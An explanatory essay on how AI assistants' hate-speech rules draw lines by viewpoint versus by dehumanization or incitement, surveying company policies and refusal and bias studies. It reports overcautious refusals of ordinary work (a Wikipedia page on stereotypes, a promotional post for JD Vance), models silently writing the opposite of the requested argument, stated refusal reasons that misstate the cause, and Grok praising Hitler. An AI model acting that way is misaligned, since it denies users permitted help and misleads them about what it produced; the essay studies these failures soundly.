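# Dehumanization and incitement as tests for hate speech in AI assistants, in place of viewpoint

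## What does it mean to draw the line on hate by viewpoint?

The companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decide which requests the assistants should refuse, and most have some rule against hateful text. Such a rule draws a hate line between what an assistant will write about a group of people and what it refuses as hateful. Critics complain that the line follows political stance, so that an assistant helps one side of an argument and refuses to help the other. One alternative is to refuse text that dehumanizes a group or incites violence against it, and to help with any other political argument, however unpopular.

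A complaint of this kind made the news on March 16, 2026. Wynton Hall, who argues in the book *Code Red* that AI systems sold as neutral carry the assumptions of the people who build them, had asked Google's Gemini to identify US senators whose statements broke its hate speech policies. Gemini named several Republicans and no Democrats, according to *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy* (Murray, 2026). It listed Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee for describing transgender identity as a harmful cultural "influence" and for using "woke" as a slur against protected groups, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas for cosponsoring a bill to exclude transgender students from sports. Fox News published the story after reviewing a screen recording of Hall's session. It later added a reply from a Google spokesperson, who said that no chatbot's responses are always perfect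 and that surveys place Gemini among the least biased models.

Cotton's entry is more revealing than Blackburn's, which at least concerns words about a group. A senator who cosponsors a bill on school sports takes a side on who may compete where, without describing anyone. Classifying that as hate speech treats a policy position as hate. If one party holds the position and the other mostly does not, the resulting list will be lopsided even when the same rule applies to every senator.

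Google's written rule leaves room for such a reading. In its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google tells Gemini to avoid statements that "dehumanize or advocate for the discrimination of individuals or groups" on the basis of a legally protected characteristic. Whether the sports bill fits that clause depends on whether the reader sees it as discrimination or as fairness to female athletes, and the clause doesn't settle which view is right. It is unclear whether Gemini relied on the clause, since the guidelines cover what Gemini writes, not what senators say.

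The case doesn't show much more than that, because it concerns one user and one tool, and Google warns in the guidelines that the model keeps producing new and different responses. Another system might have produced a different list. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that the political scientist Yphtach Lelkes and the doctoral candidate Neil Fasching compared AI models that filter hateful content and found no consistent standard among them. The Democrats whom Fox News offered for contrast are also a weak comparison, since neither was a senator and both were talking about political opponents. One was a congressman who said Donald Trump needed to be "eliminated", and who apologized; the other was a Texas politician who made a throat-slashing gesture on television.

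Above all, Gemini answered Hall's question and did not refuse anything. A model could label a bill hateful in a list and still draft a good speech in its favour, or decline to write the speech without ever calling the bill hateful. The complaint about viewpoint is mainly about refusals, and a classification is only indirect evidence about those.

### The terms

"Hate speech" has no agreed definition. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that Susan Benesch founded to study how speech leads to violence, notes in its *Practical Guide* that the phrase generally means vilifying people because they belong to a group. "I hate you" does not qualify, since it refers to no group. The phrase may mean that the speaker hates, that the speaker wants others to hate, or that the speaker wants the target to feel hated. Laws have not settled the definition either. The Norwegian provision that the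 Project quotes covers insults as well as threats, while most countries have no offence called hate speech and instead punish related offences, such as incitement to hatred.

A protected characteristic is a trait that a hate rule names as grounds for protection, such as race, religion, sex or disability. Google's *Content and Abuse Program Policy*, which applies to users of its AI developer forum, lists race or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation, gender and gender identity, plus any other characteristic "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization". Other lists differ, and South Africa's law includes pregnancy, marital status and language. Google doesn't list party membership, so a threat against people for being Republicans or Democrats would normally come under a rule on violence instead. Because Google's list is open-ended,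 somebody also has to decide which unnamed groups it covers.

A refusal is an assistant's full or partial failure to do what the user asked, on grounds of policy or safety. A partial refusal is easy to miss, as when a user asks for a speech against a bill and the assistant writes a balanced summary of the debate instead. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that refusals ranged from a curt line with no explanation to longer replies that cited law, policy or safety.

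A viewpoint-based line classifies a text as hateful because of the position it takes, such as opposition to a group's legal claims. One can detect such a line by reversing a text's conclusion while keeping its tone the same. Suppose a user requests two equally courteous essays, one for and one against admitting transgender girls to girls' teams. If the assistant writes the first and refuses the second as hateful, tone cannot explain the difference. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) tried something close to this with six chatbots, requesting Facebook posts for and against contested statements, including one on transgender women in women's tournaments and one on white Protestants' power in the United States. The chatbots were generally willing to write for one side and not the other. The researchers presented this as anecdotal evidence and acknowledged that policies other than the hate rules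 might have blocked some of the posts.

### Three tests

A test for hate speech might depend on the position a text takes, how it describes a group, or the violence it may cause.

A position test judges whether speech is hateful by the conclusion it argues for. The test is simple to apply once someone has listed the hateful conclusions, but drawing up that list is a political act. The test still has a serious rationale, because laws can strip people of rights without anyone insulting them, and a polite argument for taking away a minority's vote may do more damage than a slur. The Dangerous Speech Project calls discrimination and social exclusion important harms, but leaves them out of its definition of violence because physical violence is easier to measure and people agree more about what it is.

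A description test judges how a statement portrays a group, whatever the statement concludes. It targets dehumanizing language, which presents members of a group as less than human or other than human, openly or by implication. The Dangerous Speech Project's usual examples are insects, vermin, bacteria and cancer. Google's guidelines for Gemini also cover suggestions that a protected group is "inferior". This makes the rule noticeably wider, because it includes demeaning language, which ranks a group lower while still treating its members as human.

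A violence test is based on the consequences of speech and can be narrow or wide. The narrow version covers text that urges people to attack. The wide version covers what Benesch calls dangerous speech, meaning any expression that can make its audience more likely to attack members of another group or to accept such attacks by others. Dangerous speech doesn't have to call for an attack, and the words alone don't determine whether speech is dangerous, because the risk also depends on who is speaking, to whom, where and through what medium.

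Rule-writers rarely choose only one of the three tests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training a model on written values from the beginning, includes the rule that content "must not dehumanise, threaten, or call for discrimination against groups". The ban on dehumanising is a description test, and the ban on threats is a violence test. The ban on calls for discrimination can become a position test, since people who disagree about a law will often disagree about whether it discriminates.

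Three requests about immigration show how much the tests' results can differ. One user wants an opinion piece arguing, on grounds of wages and respect for the law, that the government should deport everyone in the country unlawfully. Another wants a text that calls migrants vermin but proposes no action. A third wants a post that urges neighbours to set fire to a hostel where asylum seekers sleep, but refers to them only as "the residents".

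An assistant with a position test may refuse the opinion piece if its makers count mass deportation as a hateful aim. It would write the piece under a description test, because the text says nothing degrading about anyone. The vermin text fails a description test, but it contains no policy to which a position test could apply. A plea for open borders on the ground that migrants are useful beasts of burden would pass a position test that protects immigration but fail a description test. The hostel post contains no degrading language, so only a violence test would rule it out, and a rule against dehumanization would not be enough by itself.

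The opinion piece is more likely to be restricted under the wide violence test than under the narrow one. In its guide, the Dangerous Speech Project cites Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, for calling immigrants and refugees a "trojan horse", as an example of rhetoric that portrays immigrants as a catastrophic threat. An essay for deportation that made this claim to an already frightened audience might count as dangerous speech even if it never compared immigrants to animals or mentioned force. How well a violence test protects political argument therefore depends largely on which version a company adopts.

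### Who wants the line moved, and where

Benesch makes most of the case for the narrower categories. She coined "dangerous speech" after studying what political leaders had said in the months and years before mass violence, and she told Angwin (2023) in *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* that she was stunned by how similar the rhetoric was from case to case. If such speech reliably precedes mass violence, it could at least serve as an early warning. Her group also argues that vague hate speech laws threaten liberty because they invite subjective use, and governments in countries as different as Hungary, India and Rwanda have used them against journalists, dissenters and minorities. Dangerous speech is a narrower category, and almost everyone wants to prevent the harm that defines it, mass violence.

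The Dangerous Speech Project does not want dangerous speech made a crime, and it rejects censorship by governments or companies as the remedy. It prefers to teach audiences to resist such speech and to encourage people to answer it. In practice, the idea has served mostly as a monitoring tool. Gagliardone (2019) found that it appealed especially to local NGOs mapping trends and possible outbreaks of violence around critical events. Using it as a refusal rule would turn that tool into a prohibition. An assistant's refusal is milder than deletion, since users can still write the text themselves. Even so, InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, already describes Benesch's work as censorship under the guise of preventing violence, so not all critics would see this alternative to a viewpoint test as neutral.

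The closest parallel in international law is Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. It bans promoting hatred based on nationality, race or religion in a way that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guidance document, lists six factors for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime: the context, the speaker's status, intent, content and form, how widely the speech spreads, and how likely harm is. Because the treaty covers incitement to discrimination, its standard is broader than one limited to violence.

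The best-known change on a platform came in January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on immigration status, sexual orientation and gender identity. Mark Zuckerberg called the old restrictions "out of touch" with mainstream discourse, Fortune (2025) reported, and the company argued that people should be able to post what politicians can say on the floor of Congress. Meta later told the Senate that it had been over-enforcing its rules and limiting legitimate political debate, which is an argument against position tests, though Meta did not put it that way. FIRE, an American free speech group, welcomed the change. EFF, which campaigns for digital rights, objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively and allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Benesch, whose work underlies the alternative to position tests, was also wary of the change. In remarks republished by Harvard's Berkman Klein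 Center (2025), she expected the site to fill with echoes of Trump's claims that foreigners are dangerous and malevolent.

Proposals aimed at AI assistants are fewer, and most come from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. In *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information*, Calvet-Bademunt (2024) urged developers to base their hate rules on human rights standards. He worried that if a few companies supply the assistants inside everyone's email and word processors, their refusals will shape what millions of people read and write. He would accept stricter rules for a tool that posts comments to Facebook automatically than for a private chatbot. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) measured company policies against the treaty and the Rabat factors. They object to rules that restrict speech that is legal but raises questions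 of tolerance and civility. They concede that it is uncertain how standards written for public expression apply to private, back-and-forth conversations. Evelyn Mary Aswad, a law professor, concludes in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) that the global standard protects people's right to seek and receive AI outputs, and that companies with general-purpose assistants should respect it.

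This human rights proposal differs from a rule against dehumanization and incitement. Calling migrants vermin without inciting anyone may well be legal. If so, the think tank's reasoning implies that an assistant should be slow to refuse, whereas a test based on how people are described would require it to refuse at once.

No one appears to have proposed Benesch's full five-part test, which considers message, audience, context, speaker and medium, as a refusal rule for AI assistants. Existing rules cover only parts of it. Google's guidelines and the values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* both rule out dehumanization and threats or calls to attack, but neither hate rule mentions the speaker or the audience. Both also keep a clause on discrimination, so a policy position can still count as hate.

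## What do AI companies' rules on hate forbid now?

Most AI companies' rules include a clause on discrimination, but these clauses vary widely in scope, and some companies that forbid promoting discrimination do not explicitly ban dehumanizing language. The documents also have different audiences. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists what customers may not do with Claude, and Anthropic can suspend people who break it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of instructions to the model about how to respond. A usage policy is only a rough guide to what a model will refuse, and Anthropic warns that a block by its automatic safeguards does not necessarily mean the user has broken the policy.

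Google's guidelines for Gemini, like the Model Spec, cover what the model writes. xAI, the maker of Grok, has an acceptable use policy for customers. Meta published a similar policy for Llama, a family of models that other companies can download and run. The standards for Meta's own chatbot became public only through a leak. The table sorts the main clauses by what they test. It uses the January 2025 version of xAI's policy and Meta's April 2025 policy for Llama 4.

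| Company | Description of a group | Violence | Discrimination | Claims and causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No explicit clause | "any act of violence or intimidation" | "promote discriminatory practices or behaviors" | "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a group |
| OpenAI | Slurs, insults, language that "demeans" or "dehumanizes" | Help with acts of violence | No separate clause, but examples rule it out | "extremist agendas that promote violence" |
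| Google | Dehumanizing a group or calling it inferior | Calls to attack | "advocate for the discrimination" of a group | None in the hate rule |
| xAI | No explicit clause | Promoting critical harm to human life | No explicit clause | None |
| Meta (Llama) | No explicit clause, but a ban on harassing or bullying groups | Violence and terrorism | In jobs, credit, housing and essential services | None in the hate rule |

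None of these companies lists ordinary political conclusions that its assistant must refuse to argue for. When stance affects the result, it is mostly because of how a general word in the rules is interpreted.

### How a ban on discrimination can become a position test

Anthropic puts its main hate rules under the heading "Do Not Incite Violence or Hateful Behavior". Users may not promote violent extremism, terrorism or "hateful behavior", which the policy does not define. They also may not "engage in or promote" discriminatory practices based on protected attributes such as race, religion, sexual orientation, caste and disability.

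A reader who thinks the law should treat gay and straight couples alike will probably say that an essay against same-sex marriage promotes discrimination by sexual orientation. Someone who thinks marriage is by definition the union of a man and a woman will disagree. The same difficulty arises on the other side of politics with an essay in favour of racial preferences in university admissions. Taken literally, the essay promotes treating applicants differently because of their race, which the US Supreme Court ruled unlawful in 2023, but supporters see such preferences as a remedy for discrimination.

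A model might refuse the essay for racial preferences if it applied the clause literally, or the essay against same-sex marriage if it interpreted the clause as meant to protect disadvantaged groups. A narrower reading would allow both essays. "Practices" could mean only conduct, such as an employer rejecting applicants by race, and "promote" could mean urging such conduct rather than arguing about what the law should be. Anthropic doesn't state which reading it intends, and the policy alone isn't evidence that Claude refuses either essay.

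Meta's policy for Llama shows that these rules can be written more narrowly. Its discrimination clause covers employment, credit, housing and other essential goods and services. Using Llama to screen out Muslim tenants would break the rule, but using it to write an opinion piece about marriage law would not.

"Hateful behavior" is even less precise. In 2024, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt objected to a similar phrase in Google's rules for users, which banned content that promotes or encourages hatred. They argued that such broad wording can backfire. Their think tank, The Future of Free Speech, favours human rights standards that require a restriction on speech to be precise enough for people to know what it forbids. Those standards bind governments but are voluntary for companies. Even so, a user could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether a harsh essay about a religion is acceptable.

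Anthropic's policy has no test based on how a text describes a group, so a leaflet that calls migrants vermin but proposes no action breaks the policy only if it counts as "hateful behavior" or as promoting discrimination. It probably would, but a moderator has to infer this. Anthropic's ban on shaming and humiliating people mentions individuals, not groups, so it does not clearly cover the leaflet.

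The clause on "conspiratorial narratives" would apply if the leaflet claimed that migrants were secretly plotting to take over the country. Anthropic lists the clause under disinformation, so it is presumably meant for false stories, but the wording does not require that the story be false. The clause also protects any "specific group, individual, or entity", and read literally, it could cover an accurate article about companies that conspired to fix prices.

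### OpenAI's hate rule and its neutrality rules

OpenAI has the most explicit description test of the five. In the October 2025 text of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids "hateful content targeting protected groups", and the ban, like Google's, covers demeaning language. OpenAI has revised the document three times since, most recently in October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce no change to the hate rule in the December 2025 or August 2026 revisions, although both entries mention small edits. The note on the October 2026 revision, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions adjusted defaults but not the hate rule. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

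Other rules in the 2025 text favour open political argument. OpenAI describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda". The assistant should generally write arguments from any point on the spectrum of opinion on request. It should present the relevant views on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but should call genocide and slavery wrong.

OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and the higher-ranked rule applies when two conflict. The hate rule is at the top level, called "root", which neither users nor developers can override. The rules on objectivity and on presenting any perspective rank lower, so the model no longer has to present an argument once it classifies that argument as hateful. Political neutrality therefore depends heavily on how the model interprets "hateful".

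The examples suggest that OpenAI applies the rule to more than how a text describes people. In one, a user asks for a list of reasons why Christians should be put into camps. OpenAI wants the assistant to decline because it cannot promote internment based on religion, race or identity. The request doesn't describe Christians in a degrading way, so the objection is to internment itself. Few people would disagree with the result, but the rule's wording about slurs and demeaning language does not explain it.

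Two further examples concern ads for a roommate in Brooklyn. The assistant should leave out "no white people" because it is discriminatory, but it should write the same ad with "no parents". Neither phrase demeans anyone. OpenAI treats race as a protected trait but not parenthood, although US housing law protects families with children.

A request for an essay supporting a ban on face veils in public, or closing the border to people from particular countries, would be harder to judge. Both policies burden people by religion or nationality, and democratic governments have adopted versions of each. The camps example might suggest refusing, while the rule on perspectives suggests writing the essay. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the October 2026 revision, arguing that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

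The Model Spec is clearer on affirmative action. In one example, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant argues that the policy fights racial discrimination by discriminating. The Model Spec is more one-sided on "conversion therapy", which is meant to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. The assistant should help a user argue that the practice is harmful, and OpenAI notes that users may criticize pseudo-scientific practices. OpenAI gives no example of a user who wants to defend the practice, and the rules leave room for the assistant to help or refuse.

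OpenAI's rule on extremism depends on which cause a text supports. Its assistant must not write anything that praises or helps a violent extremist movement, so it should refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS. But OpenAI wants the assistant to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, citing industrialization while acknowledging the millions of deaths. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats the two differently, though the reason may be that the pamphlet recruits for an active movement while the argument is about a dead ruler.

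Libertarian Guide's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* calls the Model Spec "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and cites the extremism and hate rules. That seems right, since a ban on praising violent movements discriminates by viewpoint. The best defence of the ban is that a movement's viewpoint is unacceptable because of its commitment to violence, not its place on the left or the right.

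OpenAI also makes exceptions for context and for text the user supplies. The assistant may quote a 1930s leaflet calling Jews parasites if it identifies the quotation as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. It may also translate, summarize or correct the grammar of a user's sensitive text. Read literally, this second exception would let the assistant proofread a leaflet it isn't allowed to write. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little from such help. This argument is more convincing for correcting spelling than for translation, which can bring a leaflet to new readers.

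AI assistants refuse some political requests for reasons unrelated to hate. OpenAI forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups, whatever position it supports. A persuasive speech for a candidate is acceptable if it is for a general audience, but a letter designed to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans is not. Someone who saw only the second request fail could wrongly conclude that the assistant refused it for opposing abortion rather than for targeting a demographic group.

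### The pressure for neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", because people will learn from it only if they trust it to be objective. The October 2026 Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks the person wants to hear. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court ruling should get both sides' arguments unless they request a partisan view. OpenAI admits that current models do not yet fully reflect these aims, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

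Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a similar aim. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and wants Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold. That aim is a reason to write both the essay on marriage and the essay on racial preferences, and it could guide how Claude reads the discrimination clause.

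xAI presented Grok as an alternative to politically correct assistants, with mixed results. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed outdated instructions, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and removed them. Such an instruction is not neutral, since it singles out one side's sensitivities for disregard.

Pressure from the US government increased on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, and does not regulate what companies sell to the public. The first principle, truth-seeking, calls for accuracy and for acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not distort answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity,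 equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

In one of the order's examples, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races, which is close to the complaint about unequal refusals. In another, a model told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec includes nearly the same question, and the answer it gives as correct is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be acceptable.

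The order has a political slant, because it names diversity programmes as dogma and offers no conservative counterpart. For refusals, this slant matters less than the order's exception for judgments that users prompt. A model can write an essay for or against racial preferences at a user's request without breaking the neutrality principle. The order does not tell companies to drop their hate rules, but if a hidden rule treated opposition to same-sex marriage as hateful, an agency might regard it as a partisan judgment built into the model.

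Publishing the rule would help the company's defence. The order lets vendors show their ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model), specifications or evaluations. In December 2025, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors have to supply their acceptable use policies and information about the model, and provide a way to report outputs that break the principles. A federal buyer can therefore question a vague phrase such as "hateful behavior". The answer need not apply to every customer, since Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its use restrictions in contracts with certain government customers.

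## Do AI assistants' refusals favour one political side?

In the main tests published in 2025 and 2026, researchers counted refusals by topic or by country, or compared responses to pairs of opposing requests. None of these tests reports separate refusal rates for left-wing and right-wing requests. The results suggest that assistants now rarely refuse ordinary requests about US politics outright. Some failures are less visible, as when an assistant writes a post that argues the opposite of what the user wanted. Several of the known failures affected conservative requests, but too few failures are known to show a general pattern.

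### Independent tests of refusals

In a chapter for a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested whether models will argue either side of a question. They sampled 50 June 2025 headlines from 30 news sources, ranging from Breitbart to Daily Kos. They used AI models to turn the headlines into 264 questions, such as whether the government should preserve $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting. The researchers told GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side.

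No model refused any request. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek each wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for "yes", they argued "no" less often, in 11% and 13% of cases respectively. Grok reversed at most 6% of posts on either side, and Gemini at most 3%. Like a refusal, a reversed post doesn't give users the argument they asked for, but they get no warning of it.

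Some of the reversals were of arguments more common on the right, such as posts against funding public broadcasting and posts that played down the firing of officials at independent agencies. GPT-4o also wouldn't argue that Elon Musk should face consequences if he funded Democrats, and DeepSeek wouldn't argue for banning the Free Palestine Movement from public gatherings. Other reversed posts had no obvious political side, such as complaints that event organizers worry too much about safety. But all four models wrote the requested posts in favour of sending the National Guard to quell riots in California. Greene and Shapiro sorted the results by topic, not by political side, and some topics had only five questions.

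There are also possible explanations other than political bias. The questions took each headline's premise for granted, so "no" was sometimes strange to argue. GPT-4o correctly took the "no" side in 95% of its direct answers to the same questions, which suggests that it was willing to make most of these arguments. It may have been more cautious about text meant for publication, or it may have confused the two sides because the instructions for posts were more complicated. GPT-4o also graded the responses, and its grades were 89% accurate when the researchers checked them against human coders. That error rate makes small differences unreliable, but it probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o reversed seven times as many "no" posts as Gemini.

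In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested models with requests that expressed no user viewpoint. Between July and September 2025, they repeatedly told models to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, DeepSeek 2.5% in English, and GPT-5 1.2%. Pages on US political figures drew the most refusals from GPT-4.1, and Joe Biden's drew more than Donald Trump's. This is weak evidence of favouritism in either direction, because about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text.

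The same researchers found that refusals can change quickly and without announcement. In early September 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 began refusing more pages about abortion. The researchers reran some of the prompts 100 times on GPT-4.1, which explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused in earlier rounds, 75 times. Someone who tried each page once could easily have got a refusal for one and a full copy of the other, and concluded that the model took sides.

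The Oversight Board's July 2026 study provides the clearest evidence that refusals can depend on whom a text criticizes. The Board asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of these requests when the country restricted free expression and 14% when it did not. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a protest flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law, although the Board sent its requests from Australia. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles III. A model's stated reason for a refusal is therefore poor evidence of its cause. However, the study compared countries, so it does not show whether American liberals or conservatives get more refusals.

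### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test checks for partisan bias more directly by comparing a model's responses to two requests that differ only in political side or target group. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the tester asks the model in one prompt to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, strengthens healthcare, and in the other to argue that it weakens healthcare.

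Anthropic has used this method on Claude since February 2025 and explains the scoring in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). A second AI model grades each pair on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both responses are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side, through caveats or counterarguments.
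- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

If the assistant writes three detailed paragraphs in favour of the health law and a few bullet points against it, the weaker draft gives the pair a low score for even-handedness, even though the assistant refused neither request.

Caveats are harder to interpret. If the assistant writes two equally long essays but adds "however, many experts disagree" only to the one against the law, the caveat raises the assistant's score for opposing perspectives. Anthropic treats a high score as a good sign because it means the model considers counterarguments. But the published percentage combines responses from both sides, so a model that attached all its caveats to conservative essays could get the same score as one that divided them equally. A grader might notice the imbalance when scoring even-handedness, which is supposed to cover how well each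 response supports its case.

The refusal score can miss partial refusals. The grader estimates the probability that a response is a refusal, and Anthropic converts the estimate to a yes or no at a threshold of 50%, so a response with a 40% estimate counts as compliance. The pair of responses may still fail on even-handedness, but the graders do not always agree about that. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude seemed to put more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two responses matched in substance and presentation. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. That agreement is reassuring, although both models could make the same mistakes.

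Users sometimes run informal versions of this test. In September 2026 Erica Knight, a publicist for FBI Director Kash Patel, asked ChatGPT to improve a promotional post about Vice President JD Vance. The Western Journal's *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance* reports that ChatGPT offered to make the post neutral but said it could not strengthen a political endorsement. ChatGPT then improved a similar post for Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. The first response is a partial refusal and seems to conflict with OpenAI's rules, which allow persuasive text for a candidate if it is for a general audience. Knight's complaint is reasonable, but she published only one attempt for each politician. Given how much GPT-4.1's responses to the abortion pages varied, it would take many more attempts to show that ChatGPT consistently favours Newsom.

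Even a careful paired-prompt test detects only unequal treatment. It misses the unequal burden that arises when one side asks more often for things a rule forbids to everyone.

### What the companies found

In November 2025 Anthropic published results for six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts covered 150 topics and asked for essays, stories, jokes and analysis, among other things. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, followed by Opus 4.1 at 5% and Sonnet 4.5 at 3%. Grok 4 almost never refused.

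The ranking slightly favours Anthropic's models. Anthropic tested them with a system prompt that tells Claude to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. A Claude model was also the main grader. GPT-5 gave broadly similar results as a grader, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the large gap between Claude and Llama.

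Anthropic repeated the test on newer models for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

These two figures give a rough limit on how many refusals could have been one-sided. A score of 98.3% on 1,350 pairs means that Mythos 5.1 treated about 23 pairs unevenly, and a refusal rate of 2.1% across 2,700 responses means that it refused about 57 times. If the grader marked every pair with a single refusal as uneven, at most 23 of the 57 refusals were one-sided, and the rest came from pairs in which the model refused both requests. The score doesn't show which side did worse in the 23 uneven pairs, but Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions,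 so other researchers could rerun the test and count.

A model can have a high average score over 150 topics despite a serious problem with one or two of them. With an average of nine pairs per topic, a model that refused the conservative request in every pair on immigration and transgender rights would fail only about 18 pairs and could still score above 98%. Hate rules are most likely to matter on topics like these, and would hardly ever affect an argument about health insurance. A high overall score is therefore good evidence that a model treats political requests evenly in general, but much weaker evidence that it applies hate rules evenly.

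OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of political bias used about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". In one charged conservative version, the user described the country as being invaded and asked why the military wasn't securing the border. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including unjustified political refusals. OpenAI found such refusals rare. When bias appeared, the model more often gave its own opinion, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's charged language.

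Two features of the evaluation limit what it can show about refusals. First, OpenAI describes its prompts as questions, so the results may not apply to people who want an assistant to draft a speech or a post. Second, and more importantly, OpenAI counts a political refusal as bias only if it has no valid justification under the Model Spec, which contains the company's hate rule. If that rule forbade an argument that only conservatives make, ChatGPT's refusal to make it would not count as bias. The evaluation can therefore find mistakes in applying the rules, but it cannot show whether the rules themselves favour one side.

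### Which findings concern hate rules?

Few of these results concern hate rules specifically. The clearest case comes from Dai and colleagues, who recorded GPT-5 refusing to repeat Wikipedia's page on ethnic stereotypes. It refused on the grounds that the page contained derogatory stereotypes about protected groups, and offered a neutral summary instead. An encyclopedia article that explains stereotypes does not endorse them, so the refusal looks like a failure to consider context. It does not clearly favour the left or the right.

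The same researchers tested OpenAI's separate filter for harmful text. It flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia pages, and 81.5% of the flags were for violence. Hate was therefore the main reason for at most a small share of the flags, at least for text in an encyclopedic style.

The results on LGBT topics in Greene and Shapiro's test come closest to measuring hate rules. When the models were asked for posts arguing "yes" on these questions, GPT-4o reversed 33% of them, DeepSeek 27%, and Gemini and Grok 13% each. One reversed request was for a post saying that people should be ashamed of being bisexual. A rule against demeaning language would plausibly produce that result, though the researchers could not observe the cause. The models wrote something for all 21 questions drawn from headlines that OpenAI's filter had flagged as harassment, and 16 of these questions were on LGBT topics.

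Shaming bisexual people is different from arguing about marriage law or school sports. An assistant could reverse a post that shames bisexual people yet readily write one about marriage law, and the published results do not separate these two kinds of post. The results also cover only about 15 questions, so a single reversal changes the reversal rate by roughly seven percentage points.

Many political refusals probably have nothing to do with hate. The reason ChatGPT gave Knight concerned endorsements. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on a set of character traits, including avoiding rhetoric that people could use for political ads or propaganda. If Claude refuses to write a campaign leaflet about immigration, the reason may be that trait rather than the hate rule. Gemini's list of senators did concern hate, but Gemini did not refuse the request.

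### Why slanted answers are a separate problem

There is much more evidence that assistants' own answers lean left. In a Stanford working paper from May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had users judge the slant of models' responses. Greene and Shapiro cite it as showing that even xAI's Grok 3 leaned heavily left.

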